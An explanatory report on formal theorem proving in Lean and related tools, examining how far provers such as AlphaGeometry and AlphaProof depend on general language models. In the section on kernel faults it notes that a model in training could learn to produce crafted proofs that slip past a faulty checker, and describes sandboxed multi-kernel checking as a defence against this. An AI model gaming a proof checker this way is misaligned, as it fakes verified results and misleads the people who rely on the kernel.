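# Formal theorem-proving systems and their dependence on general language models

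## What is a formal proof system, and how can it depend on a general language model?

A formal proof system, usually called a proof assistant, is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Examples include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq), but most recent work on AI and formal proof uses Lean, whose chief architect is the computer scientist Leo de Moura.

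Proofs in journals are written in prose and leave out routine steps. Referees may not fill these in, and occasionally an omitted step turns out to be false. In a proof assistant, the author has to supply every step, by hand or through automation, and the program rejects a proof with a gap. For decades this was slow work for experts. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, cites the proofs of the four-colour theorem in Rocq and the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing in HOL Light and Isabelle as examples of what this work achieved and how much expert labour it took.

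Language models now do much of this writing. A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A general model is trained on broad text and code and is meant for all kinds of tasks. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, November 2026), written for working mathematicians, reports that such models can verify extremely deep results almost unaided.

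How much of this ability comes from the general model, and how much from training and tools specific to proof? If developers can get formal ability without general ability, governments and laboratories could speed it up selectively. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. If developers can't separate the two, building better provers will also require building stronger general models or waiting for them.

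### One proof, line by line

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Programmers use types to keep numbers apart from text. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) explains to engineers new to the subject that in Lean a number ρ has the type "real number", and a proof that ρ is less than 1 has the type "ρ is less than 1". Proving a statement means constructing an object of the right type, called the proof term. Checking the proof means checking the term's type, which is mechanical.

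The example below, adapted from the *Propositions and Proofs* chapter of Lean's official textbook, derives "Q and P" from "P and Q".

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (both : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  have first : P := And.left both
  have second : Q := And.right both
  And.intro second first
```

The first line, up to the sign `:=`, is the formal statement. `theorem swap` names the result `swap`. `(P Q : Prop)` introduces any two propositions, P and Q. `(both : P ∧ Q)` assumes a proof of "P and Q" and names it `both`. The conclusion, `Q ∧ P`, comes after the last colon outside the brackets.

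The other three lines are the proof term. `And.left` takes a proof of a conjunction and returns a proof of its left half, so the second line yields a proof of P, named `first`. The third line does the same for the right half. `And.intro` takes proofs of two statements and returns a proof of their conjunction, in the order given. Here it receives Q's proof and then P's, so the result has type `Q ∧ P`, which matches the conclusion in the first line. `And.intro first second` would have had type `P ∧ Q`, and Lean would have reported a mismatch. The check does not depend on what P and Q are about.

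Writing longer terms by hand is tedious, and most people use tactics, which are commands that change the current goal of an unfinished proof. Here is the same theorem again:

```lean
theorem swap_again (P Q : Prop) (both : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact both.right
  · exact both.left
```

The word `by` opens a block of tactics. Lean then displays a goal, which consists of the facts available so far (here, `both`) and the conclusion still to be proved (`Q ∧ P`). `constructor` replaces this goal with two smaller ones, Q and then P. The first dotted line proves Q from the right half of the assumption, and the second proves P from the left half. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. The tactics have also built a proof term, and *Tactics*, a later chapter of the Lean textbook, describes them as instructions for doing so.

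Some tactics do much more. Mejari and colleagues prove that 0 < 1 − ρ whenever ρ < 1 with a single tactic, `linarith`, which derives consequences of linear equations and inequalities. They then prove it again in two steps. They rewrite the goal as ρ < 1 using the theorem `sub_pos`, which states that 0 < a − b exactly when b < a, and then close it with the assumption. Both `linarith` and `sub_pos` come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Authors cite Mathlib much as they would a textbook, and a good part of proving anything in Lean, for a person or a model, is knowing what Mathlib contains and under what name.

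### What the kernel certifies

The finished term goes to the kernel, a small program that only checks proof terms. A tactic may have bugs and a model may propose nonsense, but the kernel rejects bad terms, so bugs in tactics "do not threaten the soundness" of the system, according to Lean's reference manual. A system is sound if nobody can prove a false statement in it. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. The design also attracts people who work on AI to proof assistants, because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

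Besides its basic rules, Lean has three standard axioms, described in the *Axioms* chapter of its manual. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once a user has chosen to group them together, as a clock face does with 1:00 and 13:00. `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any type that has at least one, and the ordinary rule that every statement is either true or false depends on it.

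The Lean command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that come in through other theorems. For `swap` the list is empty. The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal by assuming whatever is missing, so an unfinished proof that uses it has the axiom `sorryAx` in its list. Authors can also declare their own axioms, and a single false one is enough to prove anything; the manual's example derives 2 = 5. Proofs that rely on compiled code for a calculation also add an axiom, since they depend on Lean's whole compiler and not just on the kernel. If the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms or fewer, the proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions and those axioms.

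That is usually enough for a person checking their own work. But Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, whose author tries to trick the system, and they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these they recommend a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes a challenge file containing the theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the other party submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, where hostile code can do no harm. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it then guarantees that the solution proves the same statements, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel. SafeVerify, also on Reservoir, similarly compares two compiled files. It runs the submission through the kernel again and allows only the three standard axioms, but it does not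 recheck the libraries that the submission imports.

Comparator's strictest mode uses several kernels by different authors. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one, which reimplements the checker in Lean and can process all of Mathlib. Another, nanoda, is written in Rust. The Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests such checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

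This caution was warranted. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Ramana Kumar found a fault in the official kernel in July 2026 that let a malicious program pass off any statement as a theorem, even under Comparator. nanoda did not share the fault but had an unrelated one. In September, according to the notes for a later version of Lean (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more faults after searching with the company's internal models, two in the kernel and one in the software beneath it. Lean's developers have fixed all of these. The three from September needed input that a person would not write by accident, but a model in training is rewarded for whatever the checker accepts, so it could learn to produce such input. Using several independent kernels makes this much harder, since one input would have to get past all of them.

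### What the certificate leaves open

Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but a reader has to judge whether that statement means what its author intended. Checking the proof with more kernels cannot establish this.

Small conventions can make a formal statement differ from the informal one. Lean defines division by zero as zero. In an example from Mejari and colleagues, an engineer estimates an unknown parameter by dividing a measurement by the input that produced it. People take for granted that the input is not zero, but in Lean a zero input gives an estimate of 0 whatever the parameter is, so the theorem is false unless the author states the condition. Informal statements can also be imprecise. Mejari and colleagues formalized a lemma from a standard 1999 textbook on identifying systems from data. The lemma's wording suggests that the claim holds for every possible sequence of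 random noise, but they found that under the book's assumptions it holds only with probability one.

A misformalization is a formal statement that does not faithfully express the intended theorem. The kernel will still accept a correct proof of it. Liehr and colleagues used a game to train themselves to spot these errors. A language model wrote two Lean versions of a theorem, one with its statement taken directly from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and the players had to tell them apart. They note that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write proofs in it.

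### General models, specialised provers and harnesses

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of text and code, as training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples of what they want, such as theorems with their Lean proofs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lean suits reinforcement learning unusually well because Lean's kernel can grade millions of proofs without human involvement and is very rarely wrong.

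A specialised prover is a model that has had further training chiefly to write formal proofs. A general model has had no such training, although its training data may include a lot of Lean. Jiang and colleagues sort models into general-purpose, mathematics-specialised, reasoning-oriented and formal-proof systems, but stress that these categories overlap. A model can also prove things without specialised training. In the lecture slides *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI with no special training for theorem proving that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the new code correct.

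Models of either kind usually run inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools (such as a search over Mathlib), sends its drafts to Lean, returns the errors and decides when to stop. The system also has a search budget, which is the computing or money it may spend on one problem. A headline score depends on the model, the harness and the budget together, so a better score may come from any of them. Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should assess the whole workflow, including what it cost and where humans intervened. This is especially important for judging dependence on general models, because a harness can call several models during one proof, and some of them may be general.

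### Four routes of dependence

A specialised prover can depend on a general language model for its weights, its training problems, help while it works, the statements it is given to prove, or any combination of these.

Provers most commonly depend on a general language model by starting from its weights. Developers rarely begin with random weights; they take a base model that already handles English, code and school mathematics, and train it further. Jiang and colleagues describe the intermediate models Llemma and DeepSeekMath, whose developers continued pretraining on mathematical text. Other teams could then use these models as a starting point for provers. The general model's contribution is hard to isolate afterwards because it is no longer a separate part of the system.

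Proof systems can also depend on a language model in a less obvious way, as a source of training problems. Reinforcement learning needs far more theorems than people have written in Lean, so developers have a language model translate problems from ordinary mathematical text or invent new ones. This practice goes back to early work with Isabelle. Bad translations do less damage here than elsewhere, because the system still gets practice from proving the wrong theorem.

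While a prover works, a general language model can help by writing a plan in English, breaking the theorem into smaller lemmas, or suggesting a repair after Lean reports an error. A prover that relies on this help needs the model for every problem, and its results can improve as soon as someone swaps in a better one.

The last way a prover can depend on a general language model is through the formal statement, which must be written before proving can start. When a machine translates a problem into a formal statement, the task is called autoformalization. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts translated the problems by hand for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. When people write the statements, the prover doesn't need a general model for them, but it can only work on problems that people have had time to translate.

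A general language model can contribute to a prover's weights and training problems before the prover attempts a new theorem. The prover could depend heavily on the general model in both ways and still run afterwards as a separate program that is useful only for Lean, even though building it required the general model.

### Two meanings of "weak"

The claim that formal ability might go far while the general model stays weak has two readings, because "weak" can mean either lagging or narrow. A lagging model is behind the best of its day. It can be a year old and a tenth of the size of the leading models and still hold a conversation, write working software and explain a contract. A model that lags today may well outdo the best model of two years ago at everything. A narrow model can do little outside mathematics, whenever it was built.

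Evidence for one reading can be mistaken for evidence for the other. Suppose that a small, cheap base model, after enough further training, proves more theorems than the largest commercial model. That would show that a lagging general model suffices, but very little about whether a narrow one does, because the small model would have read a large share of the public internet before it specialised in Lean. To show that a narrow model suffices, someone would have to build a strong prover that uses none of the four routes, or one in which people and conventional search programs do the work of the general model.

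The two readings also have different consequences for policy. If a lagging model is enough, developers who cannot afford the most advanced systems can still build good provers, but the model they start from already has the broad abilities that people worry about. Formal ability could advance ahead of general ability only if a narrow model, or something close to it, were enough.

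## How far did theorem provers get without a general language model?

Programs that search for proofs are decades older than language models. The classic ones contain no neural network, so they use no weights, training problems or advice from a general model. People write the statements to be proved, and usually also tune the search and suggest intermediate steps.

### Proof by refutation

Most automatic provers for first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is") work by refutation. The program assumes the axioms and the negation of the goal, then derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It first rewrites these statements as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". Then it applies the resolution rule, inferring "C or D" from "C or L" and "D or not L". The rule is safe because D must hold if L is true, and C must hold if L is false.

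Resolution proves the theorem `swap` from the previous section in two steps. The assumption "P and Q" gives the clauses P and Q. The negated conclusion, "not (Q and P)", becomes the clause "not Q or not P". Resolving this with Q leaves "not P", and resolving "not P" with P leaves a clause with no alternatives. Nothing can satisfy an empty clause, so the negated conclusion is false.

A prover needs a further rule, superposition, to handle equations. It matches one side of an equation with part of another formula and replaces that part with the other side. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example about magmas from Vampire, a leading prover of this type. A magma is a set with one operation, written ∘ here, that combines any two elements into an element of the set and need not obey any other rule.

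```
1.  y ∘ ((z ∘ w) ∘ (y ∘ x)) = x     assumption, for all x, y, z, w
2.  b ∘ (c ∘ (b ∘ a)) ≠ a           negated goal, for some a, b, c
3.  y ∘ (u ∘ (y ∘ x)) = x           from 1 and 1, for all x, y, u
4.  a ≠ a                           from 3 and 2
```

Vampire has to prove that every magma obeying the law in line 1 also obeys the law in line 3. Line 2 is the assumption that some elements a, b and c break that second law. The two laws differ only in that line 1 has a product, z ∘ w, where line 3 has an arbitrary element u. But line 1 expresses every element x as a product, so z ∘ w can be any element. Vampire derives line 3 by matching the left side of line 1 with z ∘ w in a second copy of line 1. Substituting b, c and a into line 3 then turns line 2 into the contradiction a ≠ a.

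In 1996 a program of this family settled a question that had been open for about sixty years. Edward Huntington had shown in 1933 that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". His student Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace one of the three:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here + stands for "or" and n for "not". Neither man could prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski later gave the problem to many of his students. In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved by hand that it would be enough to show that every such algebra has two elements c and d with n(c + d) = n(c). McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that his program EQP derived this condition after searching for about eight days on one processor, using 30 megabytes of memory.

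EQP had commutativity and associativity built into its matching, so it never needed a step to turn x + y into y + x. But this also meant that two expressions could match in an enormous number of ways. McCune had the program keep only the simplest matches, which in some cases cut the inferences from one pair of equations from millions to tens, at the risk of eliminating every proof. According to the *Robbins equation* article in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, finding the proof took fourteen searches with different settings and about five weeks of processor time in all. EQP later found a proof that didn't rely on Winker's condition. Mathematicians have studied its proofs closely but learned little from them about why the conjecture is true.

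### SAT and SMT solving

A SAT solver handles a more limited language, with no "for all" and only variables that are true or false. It looks for values that satisfy every clause on a list, or proves that there are none. Many problems about finite objects fit this form. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a $100 prize for one of them, which asks whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4, 5, has a single colour.

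*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives each number a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple contributes two clauses. For 3, 4, 5, "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" forbids three blues, and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅" forbids three reds. If the solver tries red for 3 and 4, the clauses force 5 to be blue. If 12 is also blue, the triple 5, 12, 13 forces 13 to be red. When a chain like this ends in a conflict, the solver identifies which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

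A colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, which anyone can check in a second, but none exists up to 7,825. To prove this, Heule and colleagues first removed the triples that could not affect the answer, which left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. One kind of solver split the problem into a million cases, and then each of those into many more. Another kind solved them one after another. The work took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which from a human point of view is, in their words, "a giant heap of random information". A second team regenerated the proof and ran it through a formally verified checker, which took 2,608 days of processor time, according to *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016). The theorem still depends on whether Graham's question was translated correctly into clauses, but in this case a reader can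 inspect the translation in a minute.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers add procedures for equality, arithmetic and other common subjects to a SAT solver. To use a "for all" statement, they have to choose instances of it. Suppose a solver knows that f(f(x)) = x for every x and that f(a) = b, and has to show that f(b) = a. It assumes f(b) ≠ a and searches the terms it already has for one that fits the pattern f(f(x)). Because it stores equal terms together, it can treat f(b) as f(f(a)), which fits the pattern with x = a. That instance gives f(f(a)) = a, so f(b) = a, which contradicts the assumption. The technique is fast enough that program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus rely on it. But it only matches terms that are already present, so it fails when a proof needs a term that nothing in the problem suggests.

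### Twenty-two million implications

The mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024, partly to find out what a crowd of volunteers could do with such tools. The volunteers took the 4,694 simplest laws for magmas and asked, for every pair, whether the first implies the second. By April 2025 they had answered all 22,028,942 questions, with the proofs and refutations in Lean.

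About 37 per cent of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed their own proof, since the others follow by chaining implications together or by swapping left and right. Bolan and colleagues note that the automatic prover Vampire 5.0 can prove every true implication, as can Prover9, an older program whose development has virtually stopped. For nearly every law, Prover9 proves all the consequences in at most a second.

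Refuting an implication requires a magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second. The volunteers tested every multiplication table with up to four elements, about 4.3 billion in all, in 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these tables refuted about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. Larger magmas with a simple formula, such as x ∘ y = ax + by, refuted many more. Perhaps two dozen of the remaining refutations each needed its own delicate construction. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long.

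Language models did very little of this. They wrote some code for the web pages, completed lines of Lean, and once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. On the hard cases, they suggested nothing the volunteers had not thought of. Because the models of 2024 and early 2025 were much weaker than today's, this is better evidence about the provers than about language models.

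The provers also print proofs that people can't follow. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) describes a tool that shortens them, written after Tao asked for a readable version of one. Another prover's attempt at the same theorem had run to 137 steps. The provers take their input literally, too, so when volunteers misplaced a "for all" while working on an unsettled question about finite magmas, they got several false proofs. The question was still open in March 2026, according to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026).

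Some laws hold only in infinite magmas and the trivial one-element magma, so no finite table can show that a nontrivial example exists. A prover can occasionally show this by deriving everything its rules allow without finding a contradiction, which means that the assumptions have a model. Vampire used this method to settle, in eight seconds, a pair of laws with five operations that the project had left unresolved, according to the appendix to *ALPS* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical construction. Such successes are rare. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) reports that classical tools at the largest search budget produced 110 proofs of implications on that benchmark but only four models, and that the strongest reasoning model tested found no models. The same paper settled 28 further laws by describing each infinite magma with a finite set of rules.

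### Hammers

All these provers use simpler logics than Lean's, and none includes Mathlib's theorems. A hammer lets a proof assistant use them anyway, by sending them a goal and turning their answer into a checked proof. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune et al., 2025) introduced LeanHammer, the first general hammer for Lean.

When a user is stuck on a small goal, LeanHammer first tries for a quick proof with Aesop, a search tactic that applies a set of rules. If that fails, it chooses premises, meaning earlier theorems that might help, from 265,348 candidates. A small neural network turns the goal and each candidate into a list of numbers, and LeanHammer ranks the candidates by how similar their lists are to the goal's. It translates the goal and the top 16 premises into higher-order logic, a simpler relative of Lean's own logic, and gives an external prover called Zipperposition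 ten seconds to find a proof by refutation. Lean does not accept this proof directly, so LeanHammer keeps only the list of premises that Zipperposition used and passes it to Duper, a weaker prover written in Lean, which finds the proof again in a form that Lean's kernel can check. With so few premises to consider, Duper rarely fails.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 500 theorems from Mathlib that they had kept out of the training data. Aesop with no premises proved 16.9 per cent. The system proved 27.5 per cent with premises from MePo, a selector that uses no neural network, and 33.3 per cent with the neural selector. When they supplied exactly the premises that appear in the human proof, the rate rose only to 43.0 per cent. On six projects outside Mathlib, the average was 14.9 per cent with no premises and 20.7 per cent with the neural selector.

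The neural selector depends slightly on a general model. Zhu and colleagues took networks of 23 to 82 million parameters that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, and trained them further on 5.8 million pairs of goals and premises. MePo achieves most of the same result without a pretrained network or further training. Because the two find different proofs, together they prove 37.6 per cent.

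Isabelle's Sledgehammer dates from 2006, and Zhu and colleagues call it the most successful hammer in use. They give no proof rate for it, and a rate on Isabelle's library would not be comparable with one on Mathlib. Lean's own automation has conspicuous gaps compared with older systems. In *DSLean*, Rowney, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) note that Lean has no equal to Rocq's tools for proving numerical bounds, and little for differential equations. They wrote short connections to outside programs for both, but their tactic for differential equations accepts the outside program's solution without checking it.

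### Learning without general text

A neural network can also learn from formal material alone. Volunteers on the Equational Theories Project trained a small network from scratch on pairs of laws, written as strings of characters and labelled with whether the first implies the second. It predicted these implications with 99.7 per cent accuracy, and with 98.9 per cent when trained on only one pair in two hundred, but it did not prove them.

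AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), combines a network of this sort with a symbolic engine that does prove things. The engine applies geometric rules and does algebra with angles, ratios and lengths until no new facts follow, but it cannot add to the diagram. Suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC. A standard proof marks D, the midpoint of BC, and compares the triangles ABD and ACD. D does not appear in the problem, and there are infinitely many points in the plane to try. The network suggests one, the engine runs again with the new point, and the two take turns until the proof is complete or time runs out.

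To make training data, Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could from them, and traced each conclusion back to the smallest set of facts needed to prove it. Whenever a proof used a point that its conclusion did not mention, they moved that point from the problem into the solution, so the network learned to add such points. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which had added points. None of the problems or proofs came from humans. The network had 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols.

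AlphaGeometry's training is close to learning from axioms alone, though people wrote the deduction rules and the list of constructions used to generate the random diagrams. That list already included constructions such as triangle centres. AlphaGeometry is a narrow model in the strict sense because it does not depend on a general model by any of the four routes. Its weights and training problems did not come from one, it does not consult one while it works, and people translated the test problems.

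AlphaGeometry was tested on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table also gives results for three later systems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) combines AlphaGeometry's engine with Wu's method, a procedure from the 1970s and 80s that turns a diagram into polynomial equations. HAGeo, from *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), uses hand-written heuristics to choose extra points to add to the diagram, and runs on ordinary processors. AlphaGeometry 2 is Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGeometry, described in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025).

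| System | Neural network | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | none | 14 |
| Engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | general | 15 |
| Engine, with human-written heuristics | none | 18 |
| Engine and Wu's method | none | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | geometry only | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | geometry only | 27 |
| HAGeo | none | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini-based | 30 |

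An average gold medallist would solve 25.9 problems. The small network helped the engine solve eleven more problems, while GPT-4, then one of the strongest general models, helped it solve only one more. But HAGeo, which uses no neural network, did better than the small network, and even adding points at random reached the level of a silver medallist. A good engine making many quick attempts could therefore match much of what looked like learned insight in 2024.

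AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in a larger set that covers all olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024, while the original solved 27. Its engine alone solved 16. The new network uses the architecture of Gemini, Google's general model. To test whether it also needed Gemini's knowledge, Chervonyi and colleagues took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, already trained on mathematical text, and trained it further on geometry. It solved no more problems than a model of the same size trained from scratch. The two models suggested somewhat different points, so running them together helped. Other improvements did not involve natural language. The new formal language could express 88 per cent of the olympiad problems instead of 66, and the new engine took about three seconds to do what had taken twenty minutes.

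The general model was harder to replace in the first step, translating the problems from English into the geometry language. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express. Geometry also needed its own language. At the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for the pure geometry problem because Mathlib lacked the concepts needed to state many such problems in practice, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

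### Where these methods stall

Induction is the clearest obstacle. A proof by induction shows that a claim holds for the first whole number and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The difficulty lies in choosing which claim to prove. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Assuming only that the sum so far is some square, k², is not enough, because adding the next odd number gives k² + 2n + 1, which need not be a square. If the claim is instead that the sum is exactly n², the next sum is n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², which completes the proof. This stronger claim does not follow from anything the prover has been given. Zhu and colleagues say that the provers inside LeanHammer do not support induction or arithmetic, among other kinds of reasoning.

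Long proofs are hard to find because each new formula can combine with all the earlier ones, so provers discard some formulas. Prover9 discards any that exceed a maximum length and stops storing new ones when its list is full. If these limits are too strict, it loses formulas that the proof needs. In a side project on laws with eight operations, some single proofs took Prover9 twenty times as long as all 8,178,279 true implications of the main project combined. One proof took several hours to find. Someone later found settings that cut this to 0.2 seconds, but nobody could have known them in advance.

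In the same side project, people shortened the searches by asking for a modest property first, then adding it to the assumptions and asking for more. Winker's condition had done the same for EQP. Both are examples of choosing useful lemmas. A hammer does only part of this, since it selects from theorems that somebody has already stated. Even with perfect selection, LeanHammer failed on 57 per cent of its test. AlphaGeometry learned to choose auxiliary points because its engine could generate millions of examples. Trinh and colleagues write that applying the same method to another field would require a formal version of its objects, a way to sample random premises, a strong symbolic engine, and a way to trace conclusions back. They note that combinatorics lacks most of the formal groundwork.

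None of these systems introduces a new concept. AlphaGeometry 2 failed to solve two olympiad problems because the usual solutions rely on techniques such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines, and its engine has no rules for those techniques. In principle, it could solve the problems without them by adding more points and using longer proofs, but its search ended before it found such proofs. Existing methods were also not enough for the last refutations in the Equational Theories Project, and the volunteers completed them by inventing constructions, including a version of cohomology (a tool from topology and algebra) for magmas.

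Provers without a general language model have solved open problems and outperformed olympiad gold medallists, but only in fields with a small fixed vocabulary where people had already found a good way to encode the questions. Across mathematics as a whole, the best of these tools is the hammer, which proves about a third of the theorems in a library whose definitions and lemmas people wrote.

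## What did AlphaProof learn by itself, and what did Gemini supply?

The provers in the previous section search fast, but people mostly had to decide what they should search for. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof pairs a search with a neural network that learned to make those decisions by attempting millions of problems. In July 2024 it solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, a November 2025 paper by Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and colleagues, explains how it works in enough detail to separate what the prover learned from what Gemini did for it.

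### Lean as a game

AlphaProof adapts the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It treats proving a theorem as a game in which each position is Lean's display of an unfinished proof and each move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new position or an error. The game ends when no goals remain or the budget runs out.

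AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so the shortest proof scores highest. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. In the proof of `swap_again` in the first section, `constructor` leaves two goals, and each takes one more tactic. The proof uses three tactics but scores −2, because `constructor` loses one point and the two equal branches together lose only one more. Hubert and colleagues could have added up the branches instead, but they note that their rule encourages AlphaProof to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

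AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement by using a custom tactic to replace the goal with its negation, then trying to prove the negation. The standard Lean program rechecks every finished proof or disproof, and another command confirms that each one uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### How the search chooses a tactic

The network has 3 billion parameters. Given a position, it suggests a few tactics and estimates how many steps the longest branch still needs. It can write any tactic, including one that introduces a new object. In an example from Hubert and colleagues, `let p := minFac (n! + 1)` introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, which appears in a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes. An SMT solver would not introduce this term because it only matches terms already present.

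The search builds a tree of positions with the theorem at the top. In each round, or simulation, it walks down the tree, and at every position s it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

```
Q(s, a)  +  c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)
```

Q measures how promising the tactic looks. If an estimated T steps remain, Q is 0.99 to the power T − 1, which gives 1 for one remaining step and about 0.90 for eleven. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics the search has tried less often. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried tactic a at this position, and the sum is the total for all tactics there, so a tactic's bonus grows as the search tries the others. The weight c(s) rises slowly with the number of visits to the position.

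The last factor, π(a|s), is the probability the network gives to the tactic, but the exponent removes almost all of its effect. The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* gives τ as 200, which turns a probability of 1 per cent into 0.98. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimate of how many steps remain.

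When the search first opens a position, the network proposes six tactics and Lean runs them. AlphaProof discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same position. It then passes the network's estimate of the remaining steps back up the path, updating the Q values for the next round. The search tries extra tactics at positions it visits very often.

When a tactic splits a goal, the proof needs every part, so the search uses 1 − Q in place of Q, which directs it to the part that looks hardest. Work on the easy parts is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible. Because Lean has no opponent, AlphaProof keeps a single tree for the whole attempt and can return to any position in it, whereas Go and chess programs have to commit to a move before their opponent replies.

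### Before the game: code, mathematics and Mathlib

DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on public code and mathematical text rather than starting from Gemini's weights. The text contained about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and training went through it roughly 50 times. DeepMind left out all Lean code so that the network could not memorize formal proofs of the test problems. The network's first Lean training data came from human-written proofs in Mathlib. DeepMind extracted about 300,000 pairs from them, each consisting of a position in a proof and the tactic the author used next, and fine-tuned the network on these pairs. The fine-tuning took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips working for a day).

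Dependence through the weights is therefore weaker in AlphaProof than in most provers, though it isn't absent. AlphaProof's network was first trained on an enormous amount of mathematical prose and on code in ordinary programming languages, whereas AlphaGeometry's first network was trained only on geometry. Hubert and colleagues call the broad first stage of AlphaProof's training an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller body of formal proofs, but they report no run without it.

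### Learning from 80 million statements

In the main run, AlphaProof attempted about 80 million formal statements, nearly all of which Gemini had written. People had formalized about 3,500 more. A program called the matchmaker chose each statement and decided at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. A first attempt got 250 simulations, and each failure raised the number for the next attempt by 17 per cent, up to 16,000.

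The matchmaker gave most weight to new statements and to those that AlphaProof sometimes solved and sometimes did not. A statement that AlphaProof still had not solved after eight attempts got a tenth of that weight, and one that it had proved twelve times in a row got a thousandth. The matchmaker never returned to a statement that AlphaProof had disproved. The curriculum therefore adjusted to AlphaProof's level without anyone having to grade the problems by difficulty.

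A learning program trained the network on finished proofs and disproofs, not failed attempts, with Mathlib examples making up 10 per cent of the mix. The network learned to predict the tactics and the number of steps remaining. The updated network then guided the next attempts. Over about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days, the share of statements that AlphaProof could prove or disprove rose steadily until only a fraction remained open.

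The network also became better at guiding the search. By the end, it could solve about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. This is the paper's best evidence that AlphaProof learned something about proving.

### Retraining on one problem

When AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it uses test-time reinforcement learning. It generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, trains a copy of the network on them, and keeps attempting the original problem as the copy improves. The variants may be special cases, generalizations, proposed lemmas or steps of a possible proof.

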